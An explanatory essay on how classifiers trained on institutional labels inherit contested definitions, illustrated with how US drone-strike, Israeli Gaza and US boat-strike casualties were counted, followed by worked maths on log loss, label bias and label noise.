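# Training AI on labels that encode a contested institutional definition

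## Labels, definitions and counting rules

Many machine-learning systems sort cases into categories, such as extremist or acceptable for videos and high-risk or low-risk for defendants. They learn these categories from past cases already sorted by people, who usually work for an institution with its own definitions. For example, an army that records each person killed in a strike as a militant or a civilian needs a working definition of "militant". That definition is contested if informed people elsewhere, such as those at a court or an organisation that records casualties, would define the term differently and have reasons for doing so. A model trained on the army's files learns the army's definition, and its training gives users no indication that other definitions exist.

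### Supervised learning and its measures

The usual method is supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each of which pairs information about a case (such as the text of a post, or a defendant's age and record) with a label, the answer the model should give. Training then adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A model can do well at this by memorising its examples, so the developer keeps some labelled cases out of training and checks the model's predictions on those, which is called a held-out test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presents the split between training and test data as the simple device on which the whole field depends.

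Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 held-out cases, and an agency has labelled 100 of them "militant". The model flags 90 cases, and 60 of those carry the label. These counts give four standard measures.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that match the label | 930 of 1,000 (93%) |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that carry the label | 60 of 90 (67%) |
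| Recall | Share of cases with the label that the model flags | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| False-alarm rate | Share of cases without the label that the model flags | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when the category is rare. A model that flagged nobody would score 90% here, and Google's machine-learning course advises developers to avoid the measure for imbalanced data. Switching to precision or recall does not remove a more basic limit. Every row of the table compares the model with the label, so none of the four figures depends on whether the 100 labelled men were in fact fighters. Lecture notes from Queen's University follow ordinary usage in defining accuracy as the number of predictions that match the labels. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this the label-matching conception of accuracy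 and argues that it misleads professionals, who take "accurate" to mean close to the truth about the patient.

### From the concept to the file

The word "militant" can stand for four different things. The target concept is what a user of the file wants to know, such as whether a man killed in a strike was a fighter. The institution's written definition, perhaps in a manual or a legal memo, might depend on membership of an armed group or on taking part in hostilities. The counting rule is the procedure an analyst uses to choose an entry when logging a strike with little information about the dead, and it can be much cruder than the written definition. The label is the word entered in the column, without a record of the definition or rule behind it.

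*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework that political scientists have used for decades, drawing on Adcock and Collier's 2001 work. Researchers start with a background concept that has competing meanings and narrow it into an explicit definition. They then build instruments to apply the definition, such as classifiers, annotator guidelines and scoring rules, and use them to obtain measurements. The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers have to choose which groups to include, which patterns of language count (comparing a group to an animal, for instance), who will annotate the text and what instructions the annotators will follow. Different choices at any of these steps would produce different numbers. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems'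 Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems as slippage between the levels of the framework, as when the annotation procedure misses part of what the definition covers.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe properties such as socioeconomic status and the risk of reoffending as constructs. Researchers cannot observe constructs directly, so they infer them from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Even measuring height requires some, such as whether people are wearing shoes. Each ruler reading equals a person's true height plus some error, and if the ruler is unbiased, the errors cancel out over many readings. On dating sites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. The error therefore depends on who is reporting, and averaging does not remove it.

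Measuring a construct depends far more on assumptions than measuring something directly observable. The makers of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest is therefore a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the target concept. Jacobs and Wallach's main complaint is that computer scientists tend to conflate the two and then treat the recorded quantity as ground truth.

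Jacobs and Wallach separate reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if similar cases get similar results, and valid to the extent that the results mean what people take them to mean. A counting rule can be perfectly reliable but have low validity. For example, analysts who all file every unidentified man as a militant will agree completely. Checking one measure against another helps only if the second has independent support. Jacobs and Wallach point out that scores from COMPAS would probably correlate with scores from other tools built on arrests, but the agreement would be falsely reassuring because all of these tools share the same assumption.

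Two kinds of failure need separate names because they call for different remedies. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, illustrate measurement error with the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates oxygen in the blood. The device missed dangerously low oxygen saturation in Black patients about three times as often as in white patients. Oxygen saturation is what clinicians want to know and what the device is built to estimate, so a better device would fix the error.

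A gap in definition can exist even when the records are accurate. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting what each will cost, on the assumption that the most expensive patients need the most care. But Black patients have had less access to care, so they have cost less than equally ill white patients. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. More accurate billing records would not fix this, because they would still measure cost rather than need.

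The gap can be very hard to see. Tal describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at greatest risk. The death records were accurate, and a neural network trained on them predicted well. A second model, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. More asthmatics survived, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care. The label recorded who died under the care they received, while doctors deciding on admission wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. A hospital that relied on such predictions would have given asthmatics lower priority for admission.

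The same division helps with arguments about contested categories. Whether a man who cooked for an armed group counts as a militant is a question of law and values, separate from the measurement question of whether the analyst correctly identified the dead man as the cook. Jacobs and Wallach want disputes of the first kind argued openly as disputes about values, because framing them mathematically shuts out the people most affected. Wallach and colleagues add that writing the definition down separately from the instrument lets outsiders challenge the definition without having to take apart a classifier.

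### How a counting rule shapes the labels

A counting rule matters most where evidence is thin, and it needs a default for unknown cases. If analysts count every unidentified military-age male (loosely, a man or older boy who looks of fighting age) as a militant, the militant count rises with each one they fail to identify. A default can be milder. According to its documentation, a widely used American system for rating teachers treats each teacher as average until the weight of evidence shows otherwise. That is also a choice about which mistakes to make, since it hides both very good and very bad teachers who have little data.

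Many projects begin with a seed list of known examples of the category and a large number of unclassified cases. An unclassified case may be a true negative or a positive that nobody selected for labelling, and *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) stresses that no method can proceed without assumptions about which is which. The simplest assumption, that the known examples are a random sample of all the real ones, seldom holds. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) observes that the known examples are often those that were easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. A police force that starts from its convicted gang leaders will get a model of convicted gang leaders rather than of gang leaders in general. In Bekker and colleagues' experiments, allowing for the selection improved the classifiers even when the exact selection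 process was unknown.

Some outcomes are recorded only if the institution acts. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge first releases that defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists these "selective labels" among five ways the recorded outcome can differ from the one that matters, and treats them separately from measurement error. The missing cases are rarely a random sample, because judges had reasons for detaining those defendants.

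Finally, an institution may rely on a designation list, which is an official or company register of organisations and people declared terrorist or dangerous. If a moderator marks a video as extremist because the group in it is on such a list, the label records someone's earlier decision about the group, regardless of what the video contains.

### Mistaken labels and contested ones

An annotator who misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button produces a mistaken label, and will usually correct it when asked. An annotator who gives a contested label will stand by it. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) reserve the term "human label variation" for this legitimate disagreement, and criticize language researchers for long discarding it as noise. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated language models' answers. Annotators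 disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to error.

Telling labeling errors from real differences of reading takes extra work. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of sentence pairs, annotators explained their labels in writing and later judged whether the explanations, including their own, were valid. A label that its annotator no longer defends is a good candidate for an error, while one that the annotator still defends against colleagues who chose differently probably reflects a real difference of reading.

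*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes two statistical models of labelling. In the simpler one, an observed label equals the true label plus three kinds of error, which come from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's consistent tendencies, and temporary conditions such as fatigue or distraction. The second allows each annotator to have a different valid true label. Both models are useful for crowds of annotators, but much less useful for an institution whose staff all follow one counting rule. The rule shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, so it produces no disagreement to analyse, and its effect is easily mistaken for part of the true label.

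Institutions often want all annotators to apply the same definition. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which collects annotators' differing beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A platform that has to enforce one policy on millions of posts has good reason to choose prescriptive annotation. A label is then correct if it follows the guidelines and a mistake if it doesn't, even when many people outside the institution dispute the definition.

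### Why the data cannot show label bias

Some writers use "label bias" for any systematic divergence between a proxy and the outcome of interest, as *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) does. Li and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a mismatch that differs between groups. Write *Y\** for the target concept, *Ỹ* for the label in the file and *G* for group membership. Labels are biased with respect to *Y\** if, for some group *g*,

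P(*Y\** = *Ỹ* | *G* = *g*) ≠ P(*Y\** = *Ỹ* | *G* ≠ *g*).

Label bias here means that the label is right more often for one group than for the rest. A rule that is wrong equally often for every group therefore shows no label bias, though it may still be a poor guide to the target concept.

The file contains the recorded labels, *Ỹ*, and usually the group, *G*, but not the target concept, *Y\**, which somebody has to choose. Imagine a file covering 100 dead men from each of two districts. If the target concept is membership of an armed group, the labels might be right for 90 men in each district, and there is no bias. If it is taking part in fighting at the time of death, the same labels might be right for 80 men in one district and 50 in the other, and they are biased. This is why Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish label bias from data alone.

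They also show that a test can be badly misleading when it relies on the recorded labels. Using American census records from 1994, they trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then simulated a different target concept, roughly "deserves a high income", by relabelling enough women as positive to match the men's rate. The model was more accurate for women than for men when scored against the recorded labels, and collecting more data narrowed the gap. But it was less accurate for women when scored against the simulated target, and more data widened that gap. Because the researchers invented the target, the experiment shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how common it is. Fairness checks on held-out data can have the same problem. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that a model can appear to pass one only because the measure has inherited the bias of the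 outcome, and according to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), a model can satisfy such criteria while predicting the wrong quantity.

The institution's definition can still be right for its own purposes. Hospitals record costs because insurers pay bills, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that most institutional data exists for such administrative purposes. The paper treats using cost as a stand-in for need as a natural result of how institutions generate data, though a machine-learning researcher might see it only as naive. An army planning the defence of a base may reasonably treat every unidentified armed man as hostile, because missing one attacker could get soldiers killed.

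Problems arise when someone reuses the column for another purpose but keeps its heading. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar habit in language research, where researchers name a convenient quantity after a social concept without checking that the two correspond. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) makes the point about medical records, where identical labels from two settings may differ in meaning and analysts often have to accept categories that others defined. Wallach and colleagues argue that validity always depends on the purpose and the population, so evidence that a measure works in one setting does not carry over to another. The army's count of hostile men could serve its base commander well, but a reporter who used it to work out how many civilians died could get a badly wrong answer.

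## How the dead in signature strikes were counted

American officials had to classify large numbers of unidentified dead during the drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. This was hardest in signature strikes. Unlike "personality" strikes, in which the attackers identify a particular leader before they fire, signature strikes target groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorism but whose identities the attackers don't necessarily know, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Daniel Klaidman's Revelations*. The Council's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* reports that when President Obama first learned of the practice, the CIA's deputy director explained that the agency could see many military-age males associated with terrorist activity without necessarily knowing who they were.

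Officials have never published a list of the signatures, and their remarks about them vary widely. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects several. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, described armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border, or taking part in a training exercise. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Other officials defended the intelligence as thorough, with days of drone surveillance before a strike, and argued that men who look junior can still be key to how an organisation works.

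### From the drone feed to the file

People label the records of such strikes in stages, and those records could later train a targeting system. Before a strike, analysts watch the site and try to establish how many people are there and what they are doing, but they can miss someone. Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016), an article by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, describes a strike on a house in Pakistan that killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, two Western hostages held there by al-Qaeda. The Americans did not know the hostages were inside.

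After the strike, analysts use video and other intelligence to estimate how many people died, then try to identify them. Informants, intercepted calls, local officials, journalists or relatives may provide more evidence, which can take years to emerge and can contradict the first report. In August 2012 a Yemeni cleric, Salem Ahmed bin Ali Jaber, preached against al-Qaeda, and two days later three fighters came to his village to confront him. He went out to meet them with his cousin, a policeman, and missiles hit the five men as they argued. Unnamed Yemeni officials claimed that all the dead were al-Qaeda fighters. Jaber's family spent years in American and German courts seeking recognition that he was innocent. They say that a Yemeni security official offered them $100,000 in 2014 and told them the American strike had been a mistake.

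Few of the dead have relatives who can reach a courtroom, and most have no name on record. By 2016 the Bureau had found only 732 names of people killed by drones in Pakistan since 2004. Analysts still have to classify the rest, and leaked CIA documents listed many of them as "other militants" or "foreign fighters", according to Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013). Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, objected to internal reports of how many insurgents had been killed, saying, "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks."

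### Two opposite defaults

Several administration officials told Becker and Shane (2012), for the *New York Times* article *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will*, that the CIA's method for handling unknown cases in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence cleared them after death. The Bureau, in an article carried by Airwars, understood this method to date from the Bush administration.

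Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic. They said people in an area of known terrorist activity, or in the company of a senior al-Qaeda operative, were probably up to no good. One official remarked that innocent neighbours don't hitch rides to the border in trucks full of guns and bombs. That is a reasonable guess about any one man, but applying it to every man undercounts civilians. If nine in ten of the men in such trucks are fighters, "fighter" is the best guess for each man, but labelling them all that way gives a civilian toll of zero when about one in ten of the dead are civilians.

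Some officials outside the CIA were so troubled by the method that they complained to the White House. One called it "guilt by association" and said of the analysts, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." Becker and Shane suggested that the method might partly explain some remarkably low official claims about civilian deaths. A senior official had put the number of civilians killed by drones in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits", which three former senior intelligence officials said they could not believe.

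The government denied using such a rule, first in a 2013 White House fact sheet and again in a July 2016 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. A footnote in the report, *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*, states that males of military age may be non-combatants, and that "it is not the case" that all such males near a target count as combatants. The main text adds that the non-combatant figure includes deaths where there was too little basis for judging the person a combatant.

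These accounts describe opposite defaults for counting unidentified men. Suppose a strike kills seven men. Intercepted calls identify two as fighters, relatives prove that one was a shopkeeper, and nobody learns anything about the other four. The rule that Becker and Shane describe would count six combatants and one civilian, while ODNI's would count two combatants and five non-combatants.

The footnote alone does not contradict the newspaper. A rule that exempts men cleared by later intelligence does not treat *all* military-age males as combatants, so an official could truthfully issue the denial while applying the rule. The statement about insufficient evidence does contradict the newspaper, but how much this matters depends on what evidence analysts accept as sufficient, and ODNI did not publish a threshold. If standing beside a known operative is enough to count a man as a combatant,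 few of the dead will be counted as non-combatants by default.

Both accounts could also be true, but of different years. ODNI noted that review procedures had "evolved over time" and that new information could lead to reassessment, so analysts may have relabelled some of the early dead before 2016. The evidence for both accounts is thin because Becker and Shane relied largely on anonymous officials and ODNI released no case files to check its description against.

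### What the law presumes

ODNI's stated default is the closer of the two to the law of war. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, provides that in case of doubt a person shall be considered a civilian. The article protects people from attack, so an attacker needs grounds, though not certainty, for treating someone as a target. It does not govern how analysts record casualties afterwards. But a casualty table that reverses the presumption cannot be used to check whether the attackers respected it, because the men they should have spared will be listed as combatants.

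How far the presumption binds the United States is disputed. The US government has not ratified the protocol and regards its fight with al-Qaeda as a non-international conflict. Protocol II, the companion treaty for such conflicts, has no equivalent sentence. In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon denied that customary law included any presumption of civilian status. It revised the manual in July 2023 to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

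A presumption does not help decide whether an armed group's cook is legally a member of the group. ODNI's criteria include carrying out or giving orders within the group, and performing functions like those a country's armed forces traditionally perform. A militia's cook might qualify, since armies also have cooks. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in guidance from 2009, limits membership to people whose continuing role is to take a direct part in hostilities, so it would generally treat the cook as a civilian.

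### Missing people or relabelled people

ODNI's figures cover 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. They do not separate signature strikes from strikes on identified people. Officials assessed that the strikes had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same period, using press reports, leaked documents, court papers and its own fieldwork.

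ODNI offered three reasons for gaps of this kind. It said the government has intelligence that outsiders lack, and so may know that a man listed as a civilian by an outside organisation belonged to an armed group. The government can also combine surveillance from before, during and after a strike. Finally, terrorist groups plant false reports in the local media, on which some outside counts rely. These reasons are plausible, and a count drawn from press reports can be wrong, but the public has to take the first two on trust because it cannot see the government's files. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that the government should publish the date, place and casualties of every strike, which would have allowed others to compare the two records case by case.

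Without those details, people have looked at the totals instead. The Bureau called the two minimum totals "strikingly similar". Subtracting the civilians from each total casts doubt on what this similarity might suggest, that both sides counted the same bodies and labelled them differently.

| Minimum deaths, 2009–2015 | US government | Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone killed | 2,436 | 2,753 |
| Civilians or non-combatants | 64 | 380 |
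| Everyone else | 2,372 | 2,373 |

The totals differ by 317 and the civilian figures by 316, while the bottom row is almost identical. Taken at face value, these figures fit a dispute in which both sides agree about the fighters and the Bureau has found some 316 civilians whom the government left out altogether. If the dispute were only about labels, the totals would match and the bottom row would differ by about 300.

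The totals fit other explanations too. Officials might have missed several hundred fighters and counted a similar number of civilians as combatants, which would produce the same totals. The minimums are also rough, because the lowest estimate of all deaths and the lowest estimate of civilian deaths need not describe the same version of events. But relabelling alone cannot explain the difference between the two counts, because even the government's highest total, 2,697, is 56 below the Bureau's lowest. Either the government missed some deaths or the Bureau included people whom these strikes did not kill.

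Airwars believes two strikes are missing from the official civilian figures: a CIA attack on a tribal meeting in Pakistan in 2011, which killed at least 35 civilians, and a cruise missile strike in Yemen in 2009, which killed 41, including 22 children. Airwars points out that these 76 deaths exceed the government's minimum of 64, but they are below its maximum of 116, so the totals don't prove that the deaths were left out.

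If they are, the reasons probably differ. HuffPost's *Drone 'Signature Strike' Witness Responds To Obama Speech* describes the attack on the meeting, in the town of Datta Khel, as an apparent signature strike. A rule that counts military-age males as combatants would cover men at a gathering, but not the young children in Yemen. Ignorance is the likelier cause in their case, at least at first. A leaked American record of a meeting between General David Petraeus and Yemen's president showed that the US government did not know the civilian toll.

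Fieldwork is the best available check on the official counts, but little has been done. Associated Press reporters investigated ten strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas and found that they had killed 56 civilians and 138 militants, so 29% of the dead were civilians. The official figures imply a share below 5% for the whole campaign. The ten strikes were not a random sample, and witnesses can mislead reporters, but the difference is too large to dismiss as noise.

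### "Enemy killed in action"

Leaked military slides show the labels in more detail for Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and early 2013. Its missions targeted specific individuals, so they were not signature strikes, but the military still had to label anyone else they killed. The 2016 summary does not cover these deaths because it excludes Afghanistan.

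The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reports that 27 airstrikes over five months killed 155 people, all labelled "enemy killed in action" (EKIA). Only 19 of the strikes' victims were "jackpots", the military's word for intended targets. According to the person who leaked the slides, who had worked on such missions, the military labelled a dead person EKIA unless evidence proved that the person was not a military-age male or not an unlawful combatant.

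The military could record a dead man as an enemy before confirming who he was. In late 2012 a drone fired on a man whom analysts had matched, through signals intelligence, to a Taliban subcommander named Qari Munib. The slide summarising the strike records one enemy killed in action but marks the "jackpot" as pending, meaning the military had not yet confirmed that the dead man was Munib.

The number of civilians among the dead is unknown. Nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets, but the slides do not show that these people were civilians. A Taliban commander's companions may well be Taliban fighters, and a strike that kills him and four such fighters produces one jackpot and four correctly labelled enemies. The enemy label does not show that the dead were fighters either, because it was the default and required no evidence about the person. The slides also leave it unclear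 whether the 155 includes the 19 jackpots.

The campaign's measure of success gave nobody a reason to find out who had been killed besides the targets. The slides show a success rate of 70% for airstrikes, which is 19 jackpots divided by 27 missions. The calculation leaves out those other deaths, so a strike that killed its target and ten bystanders would score the same as one that killed only the target.

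### Two tallies inside one army

The Israeli army has produced two very different counts of the fighters it killed in Gaza, using different methods. Its Southern Command estimated in late 2024 that Israel had killed around 17,000 militants. The estimate was not based on a list of names, and a security source said such figures had relied largely on commanders saying "I killed five terrorists". In January 2025, the outgoing chief of staff publicly put the number at 20,000.

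The second count comes from a military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, obtained the database's totals as of May 2025. Analysts had marked 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. They had attached a specific piece of intelligence to each death they considered certain.

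The commanders treated a person's death as proof that they had been a militant. An intelligence source who accompanied troops said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." In Rafah, one battalion recorded as terrorists about 100 people it had killed, though an officer testified that all but two were unarmed. Members of an armed group may be caught without weapons, but the absence of weapons left the battalion with little evidence that these people were militants. Officers also had an incentive to count the dead as militants. The head of an elite signals unit circulated a daily "war dashboard" of militants killed, and Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former army ombudsman, said that treating deaths as success led officers to lie about them.

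The named list has the reverse weakness, because it omits fighters whom the army killed but could not identify, and people who took part in the fighting without belonging to either group. The intelligence sources thought the true number of militants killed was probably higher. The list also leaves out political officials such as mayors, whom Israel regards as legitimate targets. +972 Magazine rejects that view as contrary to international law, so this disagreement is about the definition.

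The investigation compared the 8,900 with the Gaza Health Ministry's toll at the time, 53,000, and concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. This calculation counts everyone missing from the list as a civilian, which is also a default for unknown cases. "At least" is therefore too strong, because any unlisted fighters among the dead would lower the percentage. But the ministry's total is probably too low as well, and adding uncounted civilians would raise the percentage. For the commanders' figure to be right, the list would have to have missed almost half of the fighters killed.

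The army confirmed that the database exists and, in its first reply to +972 Magazine and Local Call, did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, when the *Guardian* asked about the same data, the army asked to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect. It did not explain the change or give its own figures.

### The dead on the boats

In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels. In these strikes, officials rely on a connection to a listed organisation rather than on a pattern of behaviour alone. President Trump declared drug cartels "unlawful combatants", according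 to an administration memo reported in *Trump declares U.S. in 'non-international armed conflict' with drug cartels* (Associated Press, 2025). Just Security explains that, in the administration's view, belonging to such a group is enough to make a person a target.

In The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing* (2025), Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said Pentagon briefers had told her that they did not have to identify individuals on a vessel before attacking it. They needed only to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate. She said they also conceded that they lacked the evidence to hold or try the survivors of one attack. The official count did not reflect this uncertainty about individuals. *Pentagon Provides Update on Operation Southern Spear* (Olay, 2025) reports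 that in December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary announced that 21 strikes had killed 82 "narco-terrorists" and insisted that all the strikes complied with the law of armed conflict.

The civilian count for the boat strikes that year was zero. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists no incident in the Southern Command area, where the strikes took place, in which American operations more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Under that standard, an incident in which civilian deaths are possible but unproven adds nothing to the total, whereas ODNI's stated rule would have counted people whose status was in doubt as non-combatants. The department also excludes civilians who have forfeited their protection by engaging in hostilities. The same report acknowledges 153 civilian deaths in Yemen, so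 the procedure does not always produce a count of zero. It does not state whether the department regarded the people on the boats as members of an enemy force or as civilians who had lost protection.

That omission matters because the government's lawyers may have used a third category. Officials familiar with a classified Justice Department opinion told The Intercept (2025) that it treats the drugs as the military target, because selling them brings in revenue, and the civilians aboard as collateral damage. If that account is right, the legal case for the strikes is based on the premise that they kill civilians, while the annual report lists zero civilian deaths.

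Critics reject the classification. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls the deaths extrajudicial executions, arguing that no armed conflict exists and that law enforcement rules apply. Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that a senior officer told a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. On 30 September 2026 a federal court in New York ordered the government to give the judge the Justice Department opinion so that he could decide whether to make it public. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the Pentagon had treated the secret opinion as "its effective law and policy" on the strikes.

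## What a classifier learns when a rule wrote its labels

A casualty file can be used as training data. Each row describes a dead person (sex, apparent age, location, what the drone feed showed) and ends with the word an analyst entered, so a developer who wants a model that recognises militants may use that last column as the labels. A short calculation is enough to work out what the model learns from them, and the same calculation applies to files of arrests or banned videos.

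### The quantity that training estimates

Most classifiers output a probability, and developers usually train them by minimising log loss. If the model gives probability *p* to "militant", the loss is −log *p* for a case with that label and −log(1 − *p*) for a case without it, so confident mistakes produce large losses. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the label, while an output of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 if the label is "militant" and 4.6 if it isn't.

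Suppose the file contains many people with identical recorded features, and a share *q* of them carry the label. The model has to give them all the same output, so its average loss on them is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The loss is smallest at *p* = *q*, where its derivative, −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero. The best output is therefore the share of such people whom the analysts labelled "militant". Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for any features *x* approaches P(*Ỹ* = 1 | *x*), where *Ỹ* = 1 means the label is "militant".

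Nothing in that calculation depends on who was a fighter. To bring that in, write *Y\** = 1 for a person who was a fighter under whichever definition the user cares about, and split the people with features *x* into fighters and others:

P(*Ỹ* = 1 | *x*) = P(*Ỹ* = 1 | *Y\** = 1, *x*) · P(*Y\** = 1 | *x*) + P(*Ỹ* = 1 | *Y\** = 0, *x*) · P(*Y\** = 0 | *x*).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) bases its analysis of faulty labels on an equivalent formula. The second factor in each product is the share of people with features *x* who were fighters, or who weren't. The first factor is how often the counting rule files a fighter, or anyone else, as a militant. *Ground(less) Truth* calls this step from the target to the record the measurement model.

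A developer who has only the file can estimate the left side of the equation but not the right side. If 97.5% of the men in a file carry the label, perhaps 97.5% of them were fighters and the analysts made no mistakes. Or perhaps half were fighters, and the analysts labelled all of them and 95% of the other men as militants. The training data and the model would be the same in both cases.

### An invented file of 1,000 deaths

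In this invented example, an agency's strikes kill 1,000 people, 800 of them men and 200 women or children. The agency counts every man as a militant unless evidence clears him, which is how officials described the CIA's method to the *New York Times*. Under a rival definition, such as one a court might apply, 400 of the men were fighters and everyone else was a civilian. Evidence clears 20 of the other 400 men, so the agency labels 780 men as militants.

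Of the 800 men, 400 were fighters, all of whom have the label, and 380 of the other 400 have it too. The formula gives 1 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975, so a model given only sex and age will output 97.5% for every man and close to zero for every woman or child. With a 50% cut-off, it flags all 800 men.

| Model | Agrees with the labels | Agrees with the rival definition |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every man | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
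| Flags exactly the 400 fighters | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |

The model that flags every man disagrees with the labels only on the 20 men whom evidence cleared. The model that is perfect under the rival definition disagrees with them on 380 men, so it would score much worse on a held-out test. It finds only 400 of the 780 labelled militants, a recall of 51%, while the model that flags every man has a recall of 100% and a precision of 97.5%. The model that flags every man would score better on the test whether or not the agency's definition suited the user's purpose.

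The agency's rule labels men militants unless evidence clears them, but a model trained on those labels comes closer to treating them all as militants. Court papers and relatives' testimony emerge after a strike, so the model cannot use them as features when it assesses a living man. *Ground(less) Truth* uses the term "model unobservables" for information that people can use but a model cannot. Here the exception only lowers the model's score by 2.5 points for every man, including those whose relatives would later have proved that they were shopkeepers.

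### Random errors and rule-made errors

Wrong labels are an old problem in machine learning, and models often cope with them well. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why for the simplest kind, in which every label has the same chance *r* of flipping regardless of the case. Take a model whose true error rate is *e*. It disagrees with the recorded label when it is right and the label has flipped, or when it is wrong and the label hasn't:

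(1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *r*) = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*e*.

As long as *r* is below one half, this rises with *e*. The model with the fewest true errors therefore also has the fewest expected disagreements, so a developer can safely pick the model that best fits the faulty labels. If clerks mistype 10% of entries at random, a model that is wrong on 5% of cases will disagree with 14% of the labels, and one that is wrong on 20% will disagree with 26%.

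Random errors do slow learning. If a fraction *r* of the labels is wrong, the differences between models shrink by a factor of 1 − 2*r*, and the data needed to detect a difference grows roughly as the inverse square of that factor. Detecting the same difference takes about 1.6 times as much data when 10% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as much at 40%.

The share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage they do. Under the rival definition, 38% of the labels in the invented file are wrong. If those errors were random, the perfect model would still fit the labels better than the model that flags every man, disagreeing with 38% of them rather than 47.6%. The rule instead makes the same number of errors on one kind of person and in one direction. The perfect model still disagrees with 38% of the labels, but the model that flags every man now disagrees with only 2%.

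Many users care less about a yes or no than about the ranking of cases, for instance to decide which ones an analyst should examine first. Suppose that a counting rule labels a constant share *a* of fighters as civilians and a constant share *b* of non-fighters as militants. For two people with features *x* and *x′*, the formula then gives

P(*Ỹ* = 1 | *x*) − P(*Ỹ* = 1 | *x′*) = (1 − *a* − *b*) · [P(*Y\** = 1 | *x*) − P(*Y\** = 1 | *x′*)].

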